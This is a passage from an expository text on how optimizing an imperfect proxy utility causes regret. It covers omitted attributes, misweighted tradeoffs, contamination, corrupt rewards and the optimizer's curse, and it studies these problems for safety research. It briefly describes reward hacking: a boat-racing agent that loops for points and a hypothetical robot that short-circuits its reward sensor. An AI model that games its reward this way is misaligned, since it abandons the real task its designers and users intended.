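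Dawes's paper illustrates this with a case from 1970s Denver, where officials could not agree on a new police bullet or on how to weigh its stopping power against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had ballistics experts rate the candidates on these three criteria, then weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one in both stopping power and safety, and the city adopted it. However, all except eight of the candidates were inferior to some other bullet, and Dawes notes that any weighting rule would have picked one of those eight. Much of the benefit came from rating the bullets on the right criteria, since the weights affected only the choice among the eight.

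### When the proxy omits an attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an agent whose utility function omits some of what a human cares about. The human cares about L attributes of the world, and the true utility rises continuously with each of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so the agent can reach only states where a cost function C, which also rises with every attribute, is zero or less. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, its floor. The human can describe only some of the attributes, so the proxy utility depends only on those and rises with each. The agent changes the world gradually, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy utility approaches the highest value it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's route.

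Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the attributes start at 3, 4, 5 and 5, for a true utility of 17. The agent can first use spare resources to reach 5, 5, 5 and 5. This is the best state available, with a true utility of 20, but the proxy score is only 10 and can still rise, so the agent continues to about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The proxy score and the true utility are then both 14.1, which leaves the true utility below its starting level. In simulations, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers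 could have put in the proxy.

The omitted attributes end at their floors because they use resources without contributing to the agent's proxy score. If one were still above its floor, the agent could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so it could not yet have reached the maximum. The agent can therefore eliminate diversity or well-being without disliking either.

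This alone does not make the outcome bad, since the omitted attributes might matter little. The paper's main theorem therefore adds a condition on the true utility and the resource limit. For every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Moving far enough in any direction then breaks the resource limit or takes the true utility below u. This condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy drives the true utility arbitrarily low, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

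To see why the condition is sufficient, we can take any level of true utility u, however low. Among the states with a true utility of at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor allows it, the agent can lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score. The new score is higher than that of any state with a true utility of at least u, so once the agent's proxy score stays above it, true utility stays below u.

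Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources the increase uses. Roughly, the condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the resources needed for an increase never become negligible, and every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. The agent then keeps giving up things whose value per unit of resource has not fallen to make improvements that are worth less and less.

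### Updating the proxy

The content recommender's first few steps were good, which suggests changing the proxy before it does harm. If utility is the sum of the attributes and cost is the sum of their squares, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the starting levels of 3, 4, 5 and 5, the sensitivities are 0.167, 0.125, 0.1 and 0.1, so revenue and engagement were the right pair to include. At 5, 5, 5 and 5, all four sensitivities are equal and the agent should stop. If it carries on to 6, 6, 3.74 and 3.74, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, and a proxy made of those two would move it back toward equal levels.

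Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the agent is efficient, then raising the proxy score also raises the true utility within some neighbourhood of the current state. An efficient agent lowers an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for the proxy. Without this assumption, the agent might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, and switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. The human must also update the proxy before the agent leaves the neighbourhood, so the agent must change the world slowly enough for people to react.

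This gives steady improvement but not necessarily the best outcome. To guarantee the best outcome, the agent must also hold every omitted attribute constant while it works. If the proxy at each step includes just the most and the least sensitive attributes, the agent keeps shifting resources from where they do least good to where they do most, until all sensitivities are equal. That state is optimal if returns diminish in the usual way (concave utility and convex cost). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is itself a hard problem.

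In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth doubts that the people who need this remedy can use it. To calculate the sensitivities, they would have to measure every attribute and know how each affects the true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a weaker rule, which is to optimize the best available proxy and stop when the true utility starts to fall. People then only need to know whether the true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. Unlike the original remedy, this rule also doesn't guarantee any improvement.

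### Neth's criticism of the conditions

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, and gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both attributes are about 3.32. An agent that maximizes happiness alone raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero, which gives a true utility of about 4.25.

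Compactness holds in this example, but whether the agent does harm depends on the starting state. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If they both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off using the agent. The floor on beauty limits the damage. The theorem covers only floors that are low enough, and floors in practice may not be.

Compactness is too strong a condition in another respect. It fails for every utility function that has a lower bound, because a sufficiently low u then excludes no state. Neth, for example, passes x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank and the agent makes the same mistake, but the condition no longer holds. It would also fail for any utility on the 0-to-1 scale used for the railway junction.

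Neth proposes two replacements. Under *Minimal Balance*, every state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Since the agent drives all omitted attributes to their floors, it ends in a state worse than the best one, and its regret is positive. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The agent then leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for the start at 3 and 3.

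Neth draws the same distinction with two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the regret as defined for the junction, about 2.40 here, so finding and maximizing the true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than that. Actual proxy loss compares the outcome with the starting point, and is 1.75 for the start at 3 and 3 but −0.25 for the start at 2 and 2.

The new conditions are easier to believe than compactness, and they still hold after a change of scale like the S-shaped one. But they assume more of the conclusion. Actual Balance is the assumption that losing a certain attribute would make the world worse than it is, and the mathematics adds only that the agent will eventually cause that loss. Whether an omitted attribute is important enough depends on the case. The answer seems clear for one of Neth's examples, a university department that counts publications and ignores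 their significance. Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run, and none of them gives the point at which further optimization starts to do harm.

### Every attribute included, but traded off wrongly

A proxy can also include every attribute people care about but weight them badly. Cross and colleagues study "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute that increases true utility but may trade one attribute for another at any rate. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that if the possible states are bounded, fully optimizing a tradeoff proxy leads at worst to the frontier state with the lowest true utility, and that some tradeoff proxy leads there.

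One half of the proof shows that a state off the frontier can't maximize the proxy, because another state has more of one attribute and no less of any other, and so scores higher. Including every attribute therefore guarantees that the agent won't settle for such a state. For the other half, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and construct a proxy with its maximum there. They can do this because no possible state is better than that point in one attribute and at least as good in the rest, which leaves room to draw a surface of equal proxy scores that touches the set of possible states only at that point.

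Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients mean more meals but less satisfaction. At one extreme of this tradeoff, the agent serves as many meals as the budget allows and sacrifices satisfaction completely. A proxy utility function can have its maximum there even if it always prefers more satisfaction, other things being equal. An agent with that proxy would pass a test that only checked whether it valued each attribute.

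How much regret a tradeoff proxy can cause depends on the frontier. If one state is best in every attribute, the frontier is a single point and no tradeoff proxy can cause regret. At the other extreme, the frontier can include the worst state of all. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus of possible states in which people most prefer the top-left corner, but the proxy scores the bottom-right corner highest, which people like least. They regard both extremes as unnatural, so most real cases should fall between them.

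The content recommender is one such case. In every row below, the agent optimizes fully under the same limit on the sum of squares, and no attribute can go below zero.

| Proxy | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| Weights of 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 | 5.47, 4.48, 5.47, 4.48 | 19.9 |
| Double weight on revenue | 7.56, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78 | 18.9 |
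| Diversity and well-being omitted | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Worst tradeoff proxy | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

Errors of 10% in the weights lose 0.5% of the utility, as the second-order result would suggest. Doubling one weight loses 5.5%, and leaving out two attributes loses 29%. The proxy in the last row does even worse, although it includes all four attributes. Such a proxy can be as simple as twice the square of revenue plus the squares of the other three attributes, which rewards the agent for concentrating on one attribute when people want a balance.

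That proxy is far from the true utility, and the theorem doesn't require it to be close. The theorem also doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. To estimate that, Cross and colleagues would need a probability distribution over proxies. They suggest one that favours simplicity, because machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, but the probability it gives to any particular proxy depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

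## When the utility is wrong on a small share of outcomes

Wrong weights and missing attributes distort a utility function in a regular way, but errors can also be arbitrary and rare. Statisticians have a standard model for errors of this kind. In the 1960s Peter Huber, a founder of robust statistics, studied data in which a share 1 − ε of the measurements come from the distribution the statistician assumes and the other ε can come from any distribution. Such contamination affects some methods far more than others. One extreme measurement can change the average of a thousand measurements by any amount, but it hardly changes their median.

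ε-contamination of a utility function can mean either that every option's score includes a small amount of some unwanted function, or that a few options get arbitrary scores, as the crash does under the spiked proxy.

### A small dose of the wrong function

Suppose the proxy is a mixture of the true utility and some other function W:

$$\hat U = (1-\varepsilon)\,U + \varepsilon\,W$$

The agent's choice x̂ has at least as high a proxy score as the best option x*, so

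$$(1-\varepsilon)\,U(\hat x) + \varepsilon\,W(\hat x) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,U(x^*) + \varepsilon\,W(x^*)$$

Collecting the U terms and dividing by 1 − ε gives

$$\text{regret} = U(x^*) - U(\hat x) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\big[W(\hat x) - W(x^*)\big]$$

The bracket can't exceed the range of W, so the regret is at most ε/(1−ε) times that range. With ε = 0.01 and a W that runs from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 0.0101. If W runs from 0 to 1,000 instead, the bound is 10.1. When the true utility runs from 0 to 1, the regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so for this ε the bound is useless once the range of W reaches 99.

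Suppose W rewards only the crash at the junction. With ε = 0.01, sending both trains straight scores 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the crash scores 0.01 times its reward. The agent crashes the trains only if that reward is at least 89.1. At exactly 89.1 the two plans tie, and the bound allows a regret of 0.9, which is the utility lost in a crash.

A weight of 1% on W can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on W's units. A hospital's proxy might put 99% of its weight on health, measured from 0 to 1, and 1% on revenue, measured in dollars. An agent that maximizes this proxy will in practice maximize revenue. Designers can restore the guarantee by dividing W by its range before mixing, but only if they know W is there.

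### A few outcomes with arbitrary scores

Now suppose the proxy is exactly right except on a share β of the reference distribution, where its scores may be anything. In best-of-n, the chance of meeting at least one wrong score has the same form as the chance of drawing the crash:

$$1-(1-\beta)^n$$

For β = 0.001, this is about 10% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. To keep it to 1% over 10,000 draws, β would have to be about one in a million.

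A wrong score does not always cause harm. If the proxy underrates an outcome, the agent passes it over for the next-best candidate, which is often nearly as good. If the proxy overrates it enough, the agent picks it, however bad it is. When no candidate has a wrong score, the agent chooses as it would have with the true utility. With utility scaled from 0 to 1, wrong scores therefore lower the true utility of the agent's choice by at most 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ on average, or about 0.1 for 100 draws at β = 0.001. At 10,000 draws the bound is almost 1, so it guarantees almost nothing.

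### What a test would have to rule out

Cross and colleagues asked how strict a test must be to exclude the worst proxies. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder drives the expected true utility down to the lowest value of any outcome, whatever the starting distribution and optimizer. A proxy is η-catastrophic if the true utility ends up at η or below, so regret is at least the maximum true utility minus η. In their scenario, designers test the agent's utility function once and then release the agent to optimize without limit.

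Their first theorem concerns a world with a finite number of outcomes, |X|, all with scores from 0 to 1. The designers accept any proxy that disagrees with the true utility on at most a share β of the outcomes, counting each outcome equally. If no outcome is perfect, meaning that none has a true utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, even one disagreement exceeds the allowed share, so only the true utility qualifies. If β is at least 1/|X|, we can raise the worst outcome's score to 1 and leave the other scores unchanged. That outcome then has the highest score, with no ties, so every optimizer chooses it.

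This is how the spiked proxy arises. The junction has only four plans, so the proxy passes a test that allows 25% disagreement, and only a proxy with no errors would pass a stricter one. Each extra switch doubles the number of plans. A rail yard with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so the test would have to rule out disagreement rates of about one in a million. Even if every sampled score is right, it takes about 3|X| random checks to be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1/|X|, three times as many as checking each setting once.

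The threshold is higher when some outcomes are perfect. Provided the true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect outcomes} + 1}{|X|}$$

If even one perfect outcome keeps its score of 1, nothing can outscore it, and some optimizer will choose it and do no harm. A catastrophic proxy must therefore score every perfect outcome below 1. It must also change at least one other score. If it didn't, its highest score would belong to a worst outcome still scored at its true value, which is the lowest. Every other imperfect outcome would then have to be just as bad, and true utility would have only two values. In a world of 1,000 outcomes with 300 perfect ones, a catastrophic proxy must therefore change at least 301 scores, or 30.1% of them.

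This protection depends on how the optimizer breaks ties and on the ceiling on proxy scores. If sending both trains straight were worth 1.0 instead of 0.9, the best plan and the crash would tie at 1.0, so the spiked proxy would no longer count as catastrophic. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts from the signallers' habits would break the tie in proportion to its starting probabilities and crash about once in 6,000 choices. But an optimizer that picks any one of the top-scoring plans could pick the crash every time. And if the proxy could give the crash a score of 1.1, one wrong score would again be enough to make the proxy catastrophic.

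### The thin spike

Most worlds have more possible outcomes than a short list can hold. In their second model, Cross and colleagues describe an outcome by several numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of objects in a box. Both utility functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The test now counts only differences larger than a tolerance α, and a proxy passes if the probability of such a difference is below β. The designers may sample outcomes from any distribution that has a density, so no single point has a positive probability.

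For every true utility function, and every α and β above zero, they prove that some catastrophic proxy passes. They build it in four steps:

1. Clamp the true utility slightly, raising its lowest values and lowering its highest by no more than half the tolerance α. No outcome now has a score of 1.
2. Find an outcome b with a true utility of 0, and add a narrow cone around it that rises to a score of 1.
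3. Add a second cone elsewhere that falls to 0, so that the proxy covers the full range.
4. Shrink both cones until the probability of sampling a point inside either of them is below β.

The proxy stays within the tolerance outside the cones, so it passes. Its unique maximum is at b, so a strong enough optimizer puts all its probability near b, where the true utility is close to 0.

Testing the worst outcome itself helps very little. If the designers always sample b, and b is the only outcome worth 0, no proxy that passes can be totally catastrophic. But for every η above 0, some η-catastrophic proxy still passes, because its spike can be at a neighbouring point that is nearly as bad.

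A limit L on the steepness of both functions was too loose to help at the junction, but it can help more here if the world has few dimensions. An error of 1 at b implies an error above α everywhere within (1 − α)/(2L) of b. With L = 5 and α = 0.1, that distance is 0.09. In a one-dimensional world with uniform sampling, the error covers at least 9% of outcomes, and a fairly lax test would catch it. In a ten-dimensional world, a ball of that radius covers less than one ten-billionth of the space.

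The theorem describes the limit of unlimited optimization, so it matters how soon an optimizer finds the spike. For the Boltzmann optimizer at the junction, the best plan starts out 6,000 times as likely as the crash, and the crash scores 0.1 higher. The two become equally likely when e^(0.1k) = 6,000, at k ≈ 87. If the signallers had crashed the trains a thousand times less often, this would happen at k ≈ 156, which is less than twice as high.

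As with tradeoff proxies, Cross and colleagues acknowledge proving only that such proxies exist, not that training produces them. They call the proxy with two cones "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, most natural proxies would serve people well. So the theorems show that a low disagreement rate does not guarantee safety by itself, but they give little reason to predict that a particular agent will cause disaster.

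### Deciding with a known amount of doubt

The agent in these theorems treats its proxy as correct, but it could instead allow for error when it chooses. One way is to rank each act by its worst expected utility over a set of probability distributions. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls this rule Γ-maximin. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case expectation of 0.28, and a bet that pays 1 on tails has one of 0.3, so an agent following the rule prefers the bet on tails. It would prefer a certain payment of 0.35 to either bet.

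Huber's model gives a set of this kind. If an act leads to outcomes with distribution P, but with probability ε something else happens, the worst-case expected utility is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_P[U] + \varepsilon \times (\text{the worst that could happen})$$

The rule can change the ranking only if some acts have a better worst case than others, because otherwise the second term is the same for every act. Suppose one act has an expected utility of 0.60 and can never yield less than 0.5, while another has an expected utility of 0.65 but could yield 0. The agent switches to the safer act when ε exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At ε = 1, the agent knows nothing about the probabilities and ranks acts only by their worst outcomes.

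Optimizing for the worst case can be too cautious. Suppose the engineers know that holding both trains at a signal is worth 0.3, but know only that sending them straight on is worth between 0.2 and 0.9. Under the worst-case rule, they hold the trains, which loses 0.6 if sending them on is actually worth 0.9. Sending them on can lose at most 0.1, so the engineers do that under the minimax regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible loss.

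Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply that rule to sequences of decisions in which the agent knows only that the reward function R lies in some set 𝓡. Writing J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under R, the agent solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\; \max_{\pi'}\; \big[J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\big]$$

The bracket is the loss from following π instead of π′. For any π, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function and the rival policy π′ that make this loss largest, and the agent picks the π that makes this largest loss as small as possible. If that smallest value is δ, no policy can beat the agent's by more than δ under any reward function in the set.

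The adversary's answer also shows which missing information matters. Regan and Boutilier's system asks the user whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its possible range, so each answer halves the range. It asks about the reward with the widest range after weighting each range by how often the agent's policy, or the adversary's, would collect that reward. Regan and Boutilier tested the system on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. After fewer than 100 questions on average, the regret was provably zero, although the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always halving the widest range, without this weighting, reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered the regret more slowly. A second test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. The regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered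 only 12% of the combinations.

These results suggest that a utility function can be vague in most places without adding regret, which is much more hopeful than the spike. But the method requires ranges that contain the true rewards. It also takes a lot of computation, since the time needed for an exact solution grows faster than the problem does. Regan and Boutilier used an approximation for the server problem.

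In the junction example, suppose the engineers trust the first three scores but recognize that they know nothing about the crash's value, so they give it a range from 0 to 1. Sending both trains straight then has a regret of at most 0.1, while the crash could have a regret of 0.9, so the minimax regret rule avoids the crash. If the engineers then ask whether a crash is worth more than 0.5 and the answer is no, the possible regret falls to zero.

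Now suppose they know that at most one of the spiked proxy's four scores is wrong, but not which one. If they choose the crash and its score is wrong, they lose up to 0.9. If they send both trains straight and that option's score is wrong, they lose up to 1.0, because the crash would really be worth 1.0. Under the minimax regret rule, they now choose the crash.

### When the contamination is in the feedback

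An agent that learns as it goes can meet contamination in the rewards it observes. The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, and each pays a random reward. If someone tampers with a share of the observations, the observed rewards are a poor standard for judging the agent. *On Private and Robust Bandits* (2023) therefore uses "clean regret", as is usual in this literature. Over T rounds it is

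$$\mathbb{E}\Big[T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\Big]$$

where μ_a is the average uncontaminated reward of arm a, μ* is the highest such average, and a_t is the arm the agent chooses in round t. The agent learns from contaminated rewards, but its regret depends only on the true ones.

Chen and Rakhlin (2025), in *Decision Making in Changing Environments*, analyse a broad class of such problems. In each round the agent sees the true observation with probability 1 − β, and otherwise sees anything an adversary chooses, possibly based on the whole history. This is harder than Huber's original model, where the contamination follows one fixed distribution. The paper proves lower and upper bounds on the loss of the best possible learner. Both depend on how badly a decision could turn out in an environment that the learner can't yet distinguish from some reference environment. Contamination makes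 learning harder because it makes more environments hard to distinguish.

More data can't always undo this. Suppose two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1, with true success rates of 50% and 51.01%, and the adversary can replace 1% of observations. If it always substitutes a success for the worse arm and a failure for the better one, both arms appear to succeed 50.5% of the time. The agent can only guess which is better, and each wrong guess loses 0.0101 on average. This loss is ε/(1−ε) for ε = 0.01, the same value as for the mixture.

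Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, allow any closed convex set of distributions for each action, of which Huber's set is one example. One case they have in mind is a household robot that can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but can only list possibilities for what the people around it will do. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set in every round. For two kinds of problem, they prove that total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. However, they measure regret against the best reward the agent could guarantee. With Huber's set and rewards from 0 to 1, contamination lowers that standard by up to ε, so an agent can meet it and still earn less than it would have without contamination.

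All these losses stay small because the contamination spoils only a small share of each arm's observations, so it can't make one arm look excellent every time.

### Corrupt rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model an agent whose observed reward in a state may differ from the true reward, and the error may recur on every visit. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In another, a hypothetical house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They considered assuming that the observed reward is always within ε of the true one, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. The boat example also suggests that spikes can occur naturally,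 since nobody built that error to defeat a test and the agent found it through ordinary training.

If the observed reward can be corrupted in every possible way, no agent can do well in the worst case. For each environment, Everitt and colleagues construct a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards and must behave the same way in both. Its true returns in the two environments always add up to the number of steps, so a higher return in one means a lower return in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the largest regret any agent could have.

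Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider environments that are easy in other respects: the agent can reach every state, can stay wherever it likes, and has plenty of high-reward states to choose from. Even with only two corrupt states, the worst-case regret per step of an ordinary reward maximizer approaches

$$1 - \frac{1}{\text{number of states that might be corrupt}}$$

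With 1,000 such states, two of them are 0.2% of the total, and the agent can lose 0.999 of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does no better. After exploring, it settles on one state, but there is always another environment with identical observations in which the state it chose is corrupt and nearly worthless, while a different state is worth 1.

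This is the four-plan problem on a larger scale, and choosing at random helps in both. An agent that tosses a coin between the two highest-scoring plans at the junction has a worst-case expected regret of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for one that always chooses the crash. Everitt and colleagues show that in the easy environments, a quantilizer, which picks at random among high-reward states, has a regret of at most about 0.06 per step if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt.

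Better information can reduce regret further than randomness can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so if a corrupt state's observed reward is too high, the agent has nothing to check it against. The robot in the shower observes a perfect reward each time it checks. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is any good. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can find all the true rewards if it can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, most of which must give correct reports. Its average regret then falls to zero.

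The majority vote works when the errors depend on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor. It fails if the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, because then every report repeats the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement need different assumptions.

Without independent reports, the agent may still be able to recognize a spike by comparing rewards in nearby states. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true reward changes only gradually between nearby states and that corrupt rewards differ sharply from those around them. Their algorithm sorts the states by how badly each one's reward clashes with the rest, then marks them as corrupt, worst first, until it reaches a state that doesn't clash with the unmarked ones. Under their assumptions, this finds every corrupt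 state. The agent then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value consistent with the trusted states around it. If some optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states, the agent loses nothing.

A test of the algorithm used two five-by-five grids in which a few corrupt squares showed a reward of 11 instead of 6. An agent that treated the displayed rewards as correct earned a true total of 48, while one that used the algorithm earned 64, the best possible. The agent with the algorithm needed about twice as many training episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards. It succeeded even on the grid where the best route ran through corrupt squares, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

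Someone has to supply the measure of distance between states, and the true reward must be smooth by that measure. At the junction, changing one switch can lower the true utility by 0.7, but it changes the spiked proxy by at most 0.6. A smoothness limit loose enough to allow the true utility would therefore also allow the spike.

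## How the number of options enlarges the loss

The spiked proxy fails because one option has a huge error. An agent can also lose utility when every error is modest and random, because the highest of many scores tends to belong to an option with a relatively large error in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied it in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

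Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) goes through a simple example with three alternatives. Each is worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the estimates is biased, yet the highest averages 0.85. With ten alternatives the highest averages 1.54, so a decision maker who trusts it will, on average, expect 1.54 and get 0.

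### The largest of many errors

Let M be the largest of n independent normal errors e₁ to eₙ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any positive t, the quantity e^(tM) is at most the sum of the n terms e^(te₁) to e^(teₙ), each of which averages e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, e^(t·E[M]) is at most the average of e^(tM). Therefore

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \;\le\; n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

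Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

For large n, the average is close to this limit. The chance that a normal error exceeds s standard deviations is roughly e^(−s²/2), which is about 1 in n when s = √(2 ln n).

| Number of options | Average largest error, in units of σ | √(2 ln n) |
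|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

When errors are normally distributed, going from a thousand options to a million raises the largest error by only half, because the normal distribution has thin tails. The largest error grows much faster when the distribution has heavy tails.

### Disappointment and regret

Disappointment is the proxy score of the chosen option minus its true utility. It is easy to confuse with regret, and Ben-Haim's notes even use the word "regret" for it. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best results. They connect the two quantities with an identity, which in the notation used here is

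$$\underbrace{\hat U(\hat x) - U(\hat x)}_{\text{disappointment}} = \underbrace{U(x^*) - U(\hat x)}_{\text{regret}} + \big[\hat U(\hat x) - U(x^*)\big]$$

The chosen option x̂ scores at least as high as the best option x*. If the scores are unbiased, the score of x* equals its true utility on average, so the last bracket is never negative on average. Average regret is therefore at most average disappointment. It can be far smaller. When all the options are equally good, for example, regret is zero but disappointment can be large.

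Smith and Winkler also considered three alternatives worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The paper's disappointment figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. At Δ = 1 the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. Disappointment falls steadily as Δ grows, from 0.85 at Δ = 0 to 0.07 at Δ = 3. Regret rises first and then falls. It is zero at Δ = 0 and at least 0.27 at Δ = 1, because 27% of choices are wrong and each gives up at least 1 in value. By Δ = 3 it can't exceed the disappointment of 0.07.

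Now suppose the true utilities themselves vary, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. On average, a share λ = 1/1.25 = 0.8 of any score is true utility and the rest is error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls λ the reliability of the scores. If mₙ is the average largest of n standard normal draws, the averages are:

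- true utility of the best option: mₙ
- proxy score of the chosen option: √1.25 × mₙ ≈ 1.118 mₙ
- true utility of the chosen option: 0.8 × 1.118 mₙ ≈ 0.894 mₙ

| Number of options | Best available | Score of choice | True utility of choice | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 0.51 |

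Regret more than triples as the number of options grows from ten to a million, but the best available option improves by the same factor. The agent therefore always loses about 11% of what it could have gained over a random choice, and the true utility of its choice keeps rising. With errors of this kind, a wider search is worthwhile even though it increases both regret and disappointment.

In general, the share lost is 1 − √λ. It is 0.5% when the errors have a tenth of the spread of the true utilities, 29% when the spreads are equal and 68% when the errors have three times the spread. For small errors, the share is about half the square of the ratio of the spreads, so halving the errors quarters the loss, as it does near a smooth peak. Among a million options, the largest error in either direction is about 2.5, so the 2ε bound allows a regret of 5, ten times the actual average.

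### Shrinking the scores

An agent that knows these spreads can correct its expectations, because its best estimate of an option's true utility is 0.8 times the score. Among a million options, this lowers the winning score from 5.44 to 4.35, the winning option's average true utility. The corrected score is the posterior mean, which is the average true utility of an option given everything the agent has observed. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short general proof that an agent that chooses the option with the highest posterior mean has zero disappointment on average, and that its choices are on average at least as good as those it would make from the raw scores.

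In this example, shrinking the scores doesn't reduce the regret. Multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent picks the same option and its regret is still 0.51. Shrinking changes the choice only if some scores are more accurate than others, or if the agent already knew something else about particular options. Suppose option A scores 2.0 with an error spread of 1, and option B scores 1.5 with an error spread of 0.5. The shrinking factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the estimates become 1.0 and 1.2, and the agent picks B.

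*SAGE* (2026), which describes an automatic search for better language model prompts, uses this kind of shrinkage. In each cycle, the search keeps the prompt with the largest measured gain. Multiplying the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The correction was large because the measurement noise was larger than the real variation between prompts.

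Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires probability distributions the decision maker may not have. If an agent assumes that true utilities vary more than they do, it shrinks its estimates too little and is still disappointed.

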